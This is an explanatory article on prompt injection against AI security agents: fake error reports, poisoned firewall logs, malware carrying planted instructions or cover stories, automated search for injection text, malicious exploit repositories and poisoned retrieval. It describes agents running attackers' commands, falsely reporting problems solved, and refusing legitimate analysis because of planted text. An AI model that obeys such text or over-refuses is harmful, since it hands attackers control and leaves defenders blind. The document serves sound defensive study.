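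A SOC could keep some of the benefit by having conventional detection software examine the original field and give the agent only a label, such as one for a known type of SQL injection. The agent would then lose the ability to find new attacks in the raw text, which is one reason to use a language model. The SOC could use labels for routine alerts and have a separate model examine the original text when an alert needs it. That model could still be wrong, but it would have no tools, so it could not run anything.

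### Fake error reports at real companies

The LogJack and AIOps experiments used practice systems. In June 2026, the security company Tenet published tests of a similar attack that reached agents at real organisations. Tenet sells protection against misbehaving agents, so it has an interest in showing that the threat is serious.

*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) describes an attack that uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. A website using Sentry includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can copy the key and send a fake report. The attacker adds a section to the report that looks like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asks an AI coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent reads this advice and runs the attacker's program with the developer's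 privileges. The program could then send out cloud passwords and the keys to private source code.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack succeeded in 85% of controlled tests and worked on the widely used coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on its fake errors. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes these agents as assistants at more than 100 companies. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed based only on finding their public keys. An attack would also require a developer at the organisation to connect an agent to Sentry and let it run commands.

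The agents ran the program even when Tenet's instructions told them to ignore untrusted data, but in Shah's tests, an instruction not to execute fixes stopped nearly all the attacks. A likely reason is that Shah's instruction ruled out a whole type of action, while Tenet's required the agent to work out which data to distrust. A report from a well-known service can easily seem trustworthy, even if a stranger wrote its text.

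Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Instead, it added a filter for one specific piece of text. Sentry can't easily tell a fake report from a real one, because it has to accept reports from any visitor's browser. It could mark more clearly which text came from outside, but that would help only if the agent took the marking into account.

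In August, Tenet presented a follow-up that is closer to security work. The attacker sends a web request that Cloudflare, a website security company, blocks as hostile. According to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Cloudflare's firewall then logs the request word for word. When someone asks an agent to review the blocked request, the agent reads a false finding in the log about the targeted company's domain settings. It tries to fix the settings, but the change sends the company's traffic to the attacker. The agent then reports the problem as solved.

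This worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* adds that the false finding was in the user-agent field, disguised as output from a security scanner. The agent needed permission both to read the firewall's records and to change the domain settings. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a set-up that might be vulnerable, including six in the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes half of the Fortune 500 as vulnerable, which seems to confuse using a product with connecting a powerful agent to it. Nearly half of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare, and a similar share use Datadog, which Tenet also attacked.

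Sentry also has its own AI agent, Seer, which can read the fake error and include the attacker's repair in its analysis. A coding agent that asks Sentry about the error then receives the repair as Seer's conclusion and runs it. The coding agent has no obvious way to tell that the repair came from a stranger, because Seer's report doesn't separate its own findings from the text it read.

### Ten attempts instead of one

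An intrusion usually leaves many log entries, and an intruder can put hostile text in more than one. This helps an intruder who wants to get a harmful command run, because only one attempt has to succeed. Hiding the whole intrusion is harder, because the intruder has to fool the agent about every suspicious entry.

Suppose the agent judges each of n entries separately, and each manipulation has the same chance of success, whatever happens to the others. If p is the probability of hiding one entry, the probability of hiding them all is pⁿ. With the 68% that Pandey and Bhujang measured for false authority, and ten entries, this is

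0.68¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

The intruder would hide all ten entries only about 2% of the time, and on average the agent would correctly identify about three of them as attacks.

If q is the probability that one entry triggers a harmful command, the probability that at least one of n entries does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the planted command in 8.8% of Shah's trials. For ten entries, this gives

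1 − (1 − 0.088)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A model that resists more than nine attacks in ten would therefore run a harmful command about 60% of the time. When instructed not to execute fixes, Opus obeyed the attacker in one of 160 trials, and the same calculation gives about 6%.

The 2% figure is reassuring only if the agent examines all ten entries. If it stops early when an alert looks harmless, as Google's triage agent does, the intruder may need to fool it only once, so the 68% figure is more relevant.

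Real attempts are also not independent. A model tends to react to the same text in the same way, as GPT-4o did when it resisted one attack five times and followed a different one five times. In the extreme case, where ten copies of a text either all work or all fail, the probability of hiding all ten entries would be 68% instead of 2%, and the probability of at least one harmful command would be 8.8% instead of 60%. Repeating a text that doesn't work helps the intruder little, so a careful intruder would vary it.

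The same problem affects the 8.8% itself. Shah gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.9% to 14.2%, which would put the chance of at least one success in ten attempts between about 40% and 78%. This interval treats the 160 trials as independent, but they consist of 32 attacks repeated five times, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

When the agent reads several log entries together, one attempt to mislead it can also affect how it judges the others. Ten claims of approval might convince the agent more than one would, or might be unusual enough to make it suspicious. A clumsy attempt could also alert it to the rest. The AIOps agents, for example, recognised ordinary prompt injections and recommended countermeasures. Pandey and Bhujang had the model process each log separately, so their results do not show which effect is stronger.

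Finally, an intruder can learn from failures. Tenet had one AI agent develop an attack on another, using each refusal to find wording that the target would accept. An intruder who writes to a company's logs normally can't see how the company's agent responds, but can practise on a copy of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the planted commands in Shah's 160 trials, yet Tenet's attack on Claude Code with the same model worked nine times out of ten. The two tests used different agent software and different attacks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of practice, but it does show that a rate of zero on a fixed list of attacks can't serve as the q in this calculation for an intruder who can write new ones.

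## What goes wrong when an agent examines hostile software?

The author of a malicious program writes the whole file, whereas an intruder can write to only a few fields in a company's logs. An agent that examines the program therefore reads little except what the attacker wrote. The attacker can also test the file on popular models before releasing it and revise the text until the models reach the wrong conclusion.

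A misled agent may call a dangerous program harmless or stop without reaching a verdict. An agent that can run commands may even start the program it was supposed to inspect.

### How planted text reaches the model

A compiler translates source code into machine code that a processor can run. It discards comments and usually any text that the program never uses, but keeps text that the program does use, such as the messages it displays and the addresses it contacts. A malware author can therefore preserve a planted sentence by making the program use it in some trivial way.

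Malware analysts rarely have the source code, so they work backwards from the machine code, a process called reverse engineering. A decompiler, such as the free tool Ghidra, turns the machine code into approximate source code, with the program's stored text still in place. An add-on called GhidraMCP lets an AI agent request the decompiled code of any function in the program. A sentence planted in the stored text then reaches the model in the middle of that code.

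Other systems give the model a summary of the file, because a whole program is usually too long for it to read. The summary lists the file's readable text, the operating-system functions the program calls, and details such as the maker's name and the version number. The malware's author can choose most of these too.

The AIOpsShield defence, which replaces outsiders' text in logs with neutral labels, would be hard to use when examining hostile software. An outsider wrote everything in the file, and an analyst needs its addresses, file names and messages to work out what the program does.

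### Attempts in real malware

The first publicly documented attempt dates from June 2025, when an anonymous user uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program's author had named it Skynet and included a request that AI models ignore their earlier instructions and report no malware. The researchers tried the code on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models ignored the request. The program seemed unfinished and may have been an experiment, since it collected sensitive files but only displayed them on the screen.

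Later malware authors tried to prevent any verdict. Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries. In 2026, a variant called Hades appeared in Python packages. Its malicious file began with a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons. SC Media reports that researchers at the security company Socket think the author wanted AI models to refuse to analyse the file. Zscaler, another security company, compared three waves of the worm and found this kind of evasion only in Hades.

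Socket's researchers, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, expected the forbidden text to work mainly on systems that give the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. They thought conventional detection rules, which look for known patterns or suspicious behaviour, would still work.

The security company JFrog found a similar opening text in a Shai-Hulud package for JavaScript (Cohen, 2026, *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*). To test whether the text worked, JFrog gave the file to several models through chat websites, programming interfaces and a coding agent. Claude refused in every set-up. Gemini refused through its programming interface but identified the malware in its chat version. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden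 code.

Cohen watched some answers as they appeared and saw the model start to describe the malicious code before a separate safety system replaced the answer with a refusal. A refusal therefore does not necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the file. A stronger model would not help if the same safety system still replaced its answer.

This is the best evidence that any of these real texts could work, but it comes from one file. Cohen does not give the model versions or the number of attempts, and notes that results will change as companies adjust their safety systems. The test also does not establish that a worm got past a company's scanner this way. The package would pass if the scanner treated a refusal as "nothing found", but would only be delayed if the scanner sent the file to a conventional scanner or a person. Cohen recommends the second approach and suggests treating the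 planted text itself as a warning sign.

Newer models still refuse some legitimate work when it contains hostile text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected real hidden instructions from GitHub and replayed them to five models. Four never obeyed, and the fifth, a small, fast model, did in about one case in five. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer in 16 of 43 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave none in 22. With the hidden text removed, four of Sonnet's refusals and six of Opus's remained, so most of the refusals seem to have been reactions to that text.

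SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team, found a more elaborate attempt in June 2026. Its report *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program for Macs that steals browser data and a copy of the user's password store, and lets an operator run commands on the machine. The team attributes the program with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea.

The program contains 38 fake system messages. Some are reports that the agent's session has expired, that the computer has run out of memory or disk space, or that operations keep failing. Others are security warnings. The author surrounded them with markers like those that analysis software uses when it presents a file to its model, apparently to make the messages seem to come from the software. A model that treated them as real might abandon the analysis because its own tools appeared to have broken down.

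SentinelLABS reports no test of the messages on an AI agent, so it is unknown whether they work. The conventional scanners on VirusTotal did not detect the program when the team published its analysis, but this is little evidence that the messages work, because they target language models. Apple had already added a detection rule that matched only that exact file.

The leaked code of Shai-Hulud contained a fixed piece of text known as the "Anthropic Magic String". According to SentinelLABS, it was meant to stop Claude Code from analysing the worm. SentinelLABS does not report whether it worked.

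### Searching for text that works

The people who wrote these programs may have guessed what text would mislead a model, but software can also search for such text. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, 2026) tested this on an agent that used Ghidra. The goal was to make the agent describe a different program from the one it was examining.

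Their planted text imitates part of the agent's own conversation. It contains what looks like a new request to the decompiler, followed by the decompiled code of a harmless program. Sentences before and after this false result suggest that the earlier result was faulty and the new one is correct. The model may then proceed as if it had noticed an error and repeated the step. Ye and colleagues found that a small model identified the source of a passage mainly by its style, which would help explain why this works.

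The software searches for effective wording with a genetic algorithm, a method that keeps the best candidates and combines them to make new ones. It scores each candidate by the probability that the model will give the answer the attacker wants. If the desired answer consists of the tokens t₁ to tₖ, and q stands for everything the model has read, the score is

P(t₁, …, tₖ | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₖ | q, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁).

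If the desired answer had three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the score would be 0.18. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring candidates, mixes their parts, replaces some words with synonyms and tries again. It stops when the model's report describes the false program and no longer mentions the real one.

The search used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the researchers could run themselves. They tested four programs on this model and on the larger GPT-OSS-120B. One program displayed a greeting, but the agent described it as calculating a series of numbers. Another checked for a file and created it if it was missing, but the agent described it as adding two numbers. Both models gave the same false description of each program, although the researchers had not repeated the search for GPT-OSS-120B.

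GPT-OSS-120B came close to discovering the deception, but it kept its conclusion despite finding evidence against it. It listed the text that each program displayed, which included messages from the real program. In one case, it explained the extra code as a leftover from older software.

Four successes out of four is weak evidence about real malware. The programs were short and harmless, neither model was among the strongest available, and the researchers give no success rate over repeated runs. Ghidra also cuts off stored text after 2,048 characters, which limits the size of the false program. For programs with two functions, the researchers had to plant text in each one and give the functions matching names. They expected a human analyst to notice such long, unnecessary text easily.

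The experiment shows that an attacker can develop the text on a small model and use it unchanged on a larger one. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) examines ways to detect such text. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) also studies attacks on AI-assisted reverse engineering.

### Malware that poses as security software

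Malware can also carry a false explanation of its behaviour without giving the model any instruction. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added such explanations to real malware. The explanations present the program as part of a known security product and its suspicious features as normal functions of that product. The researchers also changed details such as the version number and date to fit the story.

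The disguise is plausible because security software and malware often do similar things. Both may watch other programs, record the screen and start automatically with the computer. The model can therefore identify all the suspicious functions and still attribute them to a harmless purpose.

The researchers took 50 malicious Windows programs from a public collection and gave a summary of each to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could answer benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown. Before any modification, it classified 35 of the 50 as malicious. The main experiment used only these 35, so that a program the model had already missed could not count as a success for the attack.

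Gemini's error rate depended heavily on the story. When the text presented the malware as an academic sample, Gemini classified 14 of the 35 programs as benign. This rose to 18 with a story about an authorised penetration test and to 29 with one about security software testing itself. The first two stories explained why the program existed, but only the last explained why it needed each suspicious function.

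With the changed details added, Gemini called 30 of the 35 benign. In a repeat of the experiment it called 29 benign, the same number as with the story alone, so the extra forgery made no measurable difference on this model. An explicit order to call the program benign failed in all 35 cases.

The researchers also tried the full disguise on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 and adapted it for 40 malicious Linux programs. The table shows the verdicts on the modified files.

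| Model | Windows: called benign | Windows: any verdict except malicious | Linux: called benign | Linux: any verdict except malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The newer models never rated a modified program benign. Choi and colleagues count these models' other verdicts below "malicious" as downgrades, which matter because analysts often examine files in order of severity. But the counts probably overstate the effect on GPT and Claude, because the researchers compared each model's new verdicts with Gemini's original ones instead of the model's own. A program that GPT rated suspicious both before and after modification would still count as a downgrade. The researchers record nine such programs, though some may be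 outside the group of 35.

Changes in the models' stated confidence are better evidence that the disguise affected them, because here the researchers compared each model with itself. On programs that GPT called malicious both times, its confidence fell by an average of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude's fell by 0.019. Both drops were statistically significant, but Claude's was too small to matter much in practice.

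The disguise worked less well on the Linux programs because many of them resembled software for taking over internet-connected devices, and a story about security software did not fit what they did. A malware author could presumably write a better story for these programs, but the researchers did not test one.

They did test a warning. It told Gemini that the text and details inside a file were under the attacker's control and that it should treat them as claims to verify. The number of programs it called benign fell from 29 to 15. The warning changed 14 verdicts from benign to something else and none in the opposite direction. If it had no effect and each of these changes were equally likely to go either way, the probability of such a one-sided result would be

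2 × 0.5¹⁴ ≈ 0.0001.

The warning therefore almost certainly helped, but the model still classified 43% of the malware as benign. All the test files were malicious, so the experiment could not show whether the warning would make the model suspicious of genuine security software. That would be a serious problem, since the malware is disguised as that kind of software.

Claude's reasoning suggests that it did better because it often noted that real products rarely contain text explaining away their own suspicious features, and because it compared the program's functions with those expected of the claimed product. Ordinary software could check the file's claimed origin more reliably, since many companies sign their programs digitally and a tool can verify the signature without considering the file's text.

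The results leave some doubt about how useful the disguise would be to a criminal. The researchers left the executable parts of the malware unchanged but did not run the modified files to confirm that they still worked. Their system also never watched a program run, and doing so might have exposed the malware. The high success rate comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the oldest of the three models.

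### Comments written for an AI reviewer

Source code gives an attacker more room to write, because it still contains comments. In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found a customer's script with thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its servers and uses language models to check them for abuse, so it tested whether such notices could deceive the models.

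Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 malicious or abusive scripts, seven unnamed models and 18,400 requests. The researchers added between one and 1,000 comments to each script, claiming that the code was harmless. With 20 comments, the detection rate of one cheap model fell from 90% to 67%. Most other models did slightly better with the comments. With 1,000 comments, another cheap model's detection rate rose from 65% to 91%, because so many assurances looked suspicious.

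Cloudflare also concluded that a few comments work best in a large file. When comments made up less than 1% of a file, the models detected 53% of the malicious scripts, compared with 67% when there were no comments. But this comparison probably mixes the effect of the comments with that of file size, because the same 20 comments make up a smaller share of a larger file. Among scripts over 3 megabytes, the models detected only 17.6% even without comments, and 12.3% with 20 comments. Among scripts under 100 kilobytes, the comments raised detection from 94.1% to 99.0%.

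A malware author may therefore gain more by hiding a few harmful lines in a huge amount of ordinary code than by trying to persuade the reviewer. Some files were too long for the models to read in full, but the models also missed harmful code they had read.

Software can easily remove comments from a script before a model reads it, but removing everything else that explains a project is harder, because a reviewer needs some of it to understand how the developers build and test their code.

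### A security review that runs the attacker's program

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published Friendly Fire, an attack that uses this documentation. They added files to a copy of geopy, a widely used Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked a coding agent to test the copy's security. The agent ran a hostile program that they had placed among the files.

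The attack worked on two products:

- Claude Code, in version 2.1.116 and three later ones (2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199), with the models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.
- OpenAI's Codex, version 0.142.4, with GPT-5.5.

Claude Code ran in "auto-mode" and Codex in "auto-review". In both modes, an AI classifier approves commands it labels safe, so the user does not have to confirm each one. Milanov and Khlaaf call this setup out-of-the-box because they used no plug-ins or special configuration files, but The Hacker News (2026) points out that users have to turn these modes on.

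The added documentation recommended a security check as a routine step for people working on the project, without giving an obvious command. The check mentioned several well-known tools but also started the hostile program. Another file contained the source code of a harmless program with the same name as the hostile one, so the hostile program appeared to be the compiled version of that code.

This persuaded the agents partly because it fitted their task. A user had asked for security testing, and the project seemed to provide a security test, so running it required no change of goal. The agents also inspected the program before they ran it, but they compared it with a source file from the same attacker, so a match between the two was weak evidence that the program was safe.

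In some runs, the newer models noticed that something was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the program and its supposed source code were not part of the original library, and Claude Opus 4.8 saw that the program did not match the source code. Both models still ran the program, just as other agents attacked decoys they had recognised. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither model found any.

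The attack was written for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but worked unchanged on the other three models. A few weeks earlier, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing software, had made a cruder attempt by adding an instruction for AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected and stopped it, but some other agents did not.

Milanov and Khlaaf repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but do not say how many times they tried or how often it failed. Their experiment therefore shows that a review can end in a takeover, but not how likely this is.

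Success rates for similar attacks can vary widely. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured how often hostile files in a project succeeded in attacking coding agents during ordinary programming work. When the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, the attack succeeded in 45% of runs for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 12.5% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user asked for a bug fix, the rates were 15% and 2.6%. These figures can't replace the missing rate for Friendly Fire, because the files and tasks were different, but they suggest that an agent is more vulnerable when its task involves running code that came with the project.

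An attacker would first have to get the files into a library that somebody reviews. The library's maintainer could add them, as in the jqwik case, or a criminal could take over the maintainer's account. Some organisations update their libraries automatically and might use an agent to check each new version for this kind of tampering, in which case the check would start the attack.

The Hacker News reports no known use of Friendly Fire by criminals. The demonstration ended once the hostile program had started, without stealing data or spreading to other machines. The agent's software did not isolate the program in a sandbox, a restricted environment that might have limited the damage.

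Milanov and Khlaaf informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although such attacks fall outside the companies' policies for reporting security flaws. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* reports that neither company had answered its request for comment by publication.

### Is AI code review worth the risk?

Based on their experiment, Milanov and Khlaaf advise organisations with safety-critical systems not to let any AI agent read untrusted data if the agent can run code or reach sensitive systems. They give the same advice about agents that cannot run anything but whose answers inform security decisions. They also suspect that defensive AI may create more danger than it removes, and argue that nobody has adequately demonstrated the offensive abilities it is supposed to counter.

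The experiment supports the first part of this advice. The attack worked across four models from two companies, and it could expose passwords and private code on a reviewer's machine. Asking a person to approve every command would prevent some attacks, but Milanov and Khlaaf point out that people tire of repeated requests and start to approve them without much thought. That would be a particular problem here because the command looks like a normal part of the review.

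ALIBI partly supports the advice about agents that only give verdicts. Gemini could not run the malware it examined, but a company that relied on its verdict might have installed the program. The results for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are less alarming because neither gave a benign verdict. A company could still use such a model to decide what to examine first, as long as files judged benign still went through other checks.

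The broader claim about defensive AI requires comparing harm with benefit, but Milanov and Khlaaf did not measure how often agents encounter such attacks, how often the attacks succeed or how many real flaws the agents find. Their argument about offensive abilities has also weakened since July, because Microsoft has described how a hacking group used ARTEX in the ConnectWise attacks.

There is some evidence that AI review finds real flaws. In the decoy experiments by Roh and colleagues, the agent that read each application's code listed the vulnerable part among the likely targets in more than half of the cases. Such a list would give a human reviewer a useful start, though it does not prove that a flaw exists. According to an ITPro headline, OpenAI says a new model found thousands of flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. That figure is the developer's own, and it does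 not show how many of the flaws were serious.

Eljan Mahammadli, who works on AI provenance at Polygraf AI, argues that Friendly Fire does not make AI unsuitable for defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli blames the practice of letting one agent read untrusted data, run commands and access sensitive systems. On this view, developers should separate these powers instead of giving up AI review.

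This position is more convincing because much of code review is reading. An agent that couldn't run commands could have looked for flaws in the modified library, but it could not have started the hostile program. It would miss some flaws that appear only when the software runs, and a person or another system would have to test its suspicions somewhere with no valuable data.

Such an agent could still overlook a flaw or accept a false explanation. If its review supplements existing checks, the organisation would usually be no worse off than without it. But if an attacker takes over the agent, the organisation would have been safer if the agent had never opened the files.

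## Can an agent rely on public exploits, advisories and threat reports?

People publish new software flaws every day after a model's training ends, so security agents search the web. When a testing agent reads a version number in a banner, it looks for an advisory (a notice that describes a flaw and lists the affected versions) and then for code that exploits the flaw. A SOC agent looks up an address from its logs in lists of known attackers. After an intrusion, an agent may search for instructions on repairing the damaged system.

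An attacker can mislead an agent that relies on public sources by publishing a page the agent is likely to find, without access to the target or the defender's logs. The attacker can't choose which agents read the page, but many may read it.

### From a web page to a report

Suppose a criminal publishes a page about a new flaw in a popular program and falsely claims that an older version is safe. A SOC agent finds the page and saves a summary in its company's knowledge base for later use. A month later, another agent checks whether the company's servers are exposed. Its software searches the knowledge base for passages similar to the question and adds the best matches to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The agent reads the summary and reports that the servers running the older version are safe.

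The report may cite the company's own knowledge base, so its readers can't tell that a stranger made the claim. If the company shares the report, someone else may mistake it for independent confirmation of the claim.

A few false texts can be enough to mislead a retrieval system. To work, a planted text must rank among the closest matches to the question and lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues planted five such texts per question in a database of millions, and the attack succeeded about 90% of the time (*PoisonedRAG*, USENIX Security 2025). They used general-knowledge questions and put the texts straight into the database, so the result doesn't show how often a hostile web page would get into a security team's database.

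But false pages do spread to other sites. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported that the security company Island had found nearly 7,600 malicious code repositories on GitHub. More than 800 of them posed as add-ons for AI agents. According to Techzine, over 600 listings for the fake projects had appeared in public catalogues of AI tools, although Island could not determine whether people had added them or software had indexed them. An agent that found the same project in several catalogues might wrongly conclude that several people had checked it.

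### Exploits that attack their user

When researchers find a flaw, they often publish a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates it. Testers use these programs to show clients that a flaw is real. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counted about 8,000 known flaws with exploit code on GitHub. Exploit-DB, an established database, checks the exploits it publishes, but GitHub does not. Some of the programs on GitHub also attack the computer that runs them, for example by stealing its data.

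*Beyond the Surface* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022) was the first large study of malicious exploit repositories. The researchers searched repositories for known malicious network addresses, infected programs and encoded commands. Bitdefender reported the study's original finding that 4,893 of 47,313 repositories (10.3%) contained malware. A revised version from June 2023 reduced this to 899 of 47,285 (1.9%). News articles from 2022 still give the higher figure, so an agent that searches for the study may well report the withdrawn figure.

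A later study removed duplicates, which are common because users copy each other's repositories. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *SecurePoC*, examined 20,423 different repositories collected in 2022 and 2024. Their software found programs or web addresses worth checking in 4,839 of them. An experienced analyst reviewed a sample of 312 such repositories and confirmed malicious content in 33, or about 10.5%. Applying this rate to all 4,839 gives

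0.105 × 4,839 ≈ 508,

which is 2.5% of the whole collection. The figure of 508 is therefore an estimate and not a count. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1.8% and 3.4%. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out repositories whose only warning signs were numerical network addresses or encoded commands.

Even a rate of 2.5% matters to an agent that runs many exploits. If it ran code from 20 repositories chosen at random, the probability of running at least one malicious program would be

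1 − (1 − 0.025)²⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Agents don't choose exploits at random. The risk may be higher for a newly disclosed flaw, because few exploits are available and criminals know that testers are in a hurry.

Simple checks do little to identify malicious repositories. In the first study, the numbers of stars (users' marks of approval) and copies did not distinguish them from honest ones. Criminals can also fake this approval. The security company Datadog studied MUT-1244, a group exposed in December 2024, and found GitHub accounts that promoted each other's malicious repositories. The group hid its commands in various places, including a configuration file more than 45,000 lines long.

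Virus scanners can flag genuine exploits as malicious because they look a lot like malware. In the *SecurePoC* sample, VirusTotal flagged 281 programs and web addresses, but the analyst confirmed only 43 of them as malicious. An agent that rejected everything VirusTotal flagged would discard many useful exploits.

### The ChocoPoC campaign

Scanners can also miss real malware. In June 2026, a GitHub user suggested two exploits to YesWeHack, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and penetration tests. YesWeHack's *Don't eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026) describes how the company's staff inspected one before running it. The exploit required an unfamiliar software package, which required another. The second package supposedly added colour to text, and a VirusTotal scan found nothing wrong with it. But it contained a compiled program that, when the exploit ran, installed malware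 that could steal passwords and files and run commands for its operator.

The malware activated only when run as part of the exploit, so testing the package alone in a sandbox would not have revealed it. The exploit also worked as advertised, according to UT Austin RSOC's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026). A tester who judged the code by whether it broke into the target would therefore have found it satisfactory.

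YesWeHack and the security company Sekoia concluded with high confidence that a single attacker was behind seven such repositories, published between November 2025 and June 2026. Each offered an exploit for a serious, recently disclosed flaw. Downloads of the malicious packages rose when such flaws became public. One package had about 2,400 downloads, although this does not show how many computers the attacker controlled.

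One of the infected exploits also ended up in MDUT Extend, a Chinese penetration-testing tool. People who used that tool could have run the malicious code without visiting the attacker's page. The same could happen to an AI agent whose developers add public exploits to its tools. The agent would probably treat the exploits as its own tools and might not inspect them.

ChocoPoC is one of several campaigns against people in security work. Trend Micro found that a fake exploit for the Windows flaw LDAPNightmare stole information from researchers who ran it. In December 2025, ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* warned of fake exploits with descriptions probably written by AI. TechRadar's *Dangerous WebRAT malware now being spread by GitHub repositories* reports that 15 repositories spread the malware. Paganini (2026), in *Fake GitHub Security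 Tools Infect Over 2,000 PCs With Malware*, describes a campaign that used fake security tools instead of exploits.

### Have agents run malicious exploits?

These campaigns harmed people or were meant to. They are weaker evidence of harm to agents, because a download count can't show whether a person or an agent installed the package. An agent might be safer than a hurried tester, since it can quickly read every package an exploit requires, but it might also run the exploit immediately because that is the next step of its task.

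Most of the direct evidence concerns coding agents. When Island tested whether AI assistants would find the fake repositories on GitHub, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all recommended some to the user. Techzine reports that in one limited test, Claude Code copied a malicious repository and downloaded its files, but noticed suspicious signs and stopped before the malware ran. Island cautioned that this test did not show how reliably agents would stop in time.

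eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration in which Mozilla's 0DIN team used a repository that looked clean to get Claude Code to open a reverse shell on a developer's machine. The agent fetched and ran the hostile command during routine set-up.

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that agents had installed suspicious code inside real corporate networks. Researchers had found 120 web domains where documentation written for AI agents contained unclaimed references, which a criminal could take over. In October, *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware* (Ahmed, 2026) described a repository designed for coding agents, containing malware that gives attackers remote access to a developer's Windows PC.

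None of these tests measured how often a penetration-testing agent runs a malicious exploit for a real flaw. The closest evidence is the bait experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, in which such agents almost always ran a flawed program after inspecting it and finding nothing malicious. Most people would also have found nothing malicious in the visible part of the ChocoPoC exploits.

### False threat intelligence

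Threat intelligence is information about attackers, such as their methods, malicious programs and the network addresses they use. Security teams collect it from companies, public reports and social media, and increasingly use software to extract the facts. A false report could lead an agent to block a harmless address, blame the wrong group or look for the wrong signs of an intrusion.

Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on real threat descriptions and used it to write false ones (*Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, 2021). Cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters, who search networks for hidden intruders, were as likely to accept the false descriptions as the real ones. The researchers also added false descriptions to a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a program and the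 flaw it exploits. Queries about those facts then returned wrong answers.

Experts in the 2021 study could not identify false reports by their style. This is probably still true, because current models write far more convincingly than GPT-2, so an agent should not rely on style either. The experiment shows how hard it is to judge a report from its text alone. It doesn't measure how often a false report would deceive a working team, because analysts at work can also check who published the report and whether its details match their own logs.

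The 2021 study did not cover agents that write to a knowledge base. When such an agent summarises a page, it can turn a tentative claim into a plain statement, and the next agent sees only the statement. *PoisonedRAG* suggests that a few such entries could change an answer. However, its questions had short factual answers, whereas an investigation usually involves several searches and evidence from the company's own systems. An agent that compares these results may notice a contradiction.

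Honest reports can also mislead an agent because they often quote hostile text. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a report on instructions hidden in web pages. The report begins with a request that AI agents treat its examples as educational and not follow them. Such a notice might help a careful model, but it is also an instruction from a web page, and a criminal could write one just as easily.

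### Reports of flaws that do not exist

Language models have also made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Some people send such reports to software projects hoping for a reward, often without checking what the model wrote. The reports may include invented functions or a crash that never happened, and the project's developers have to investigate before they can reject them.

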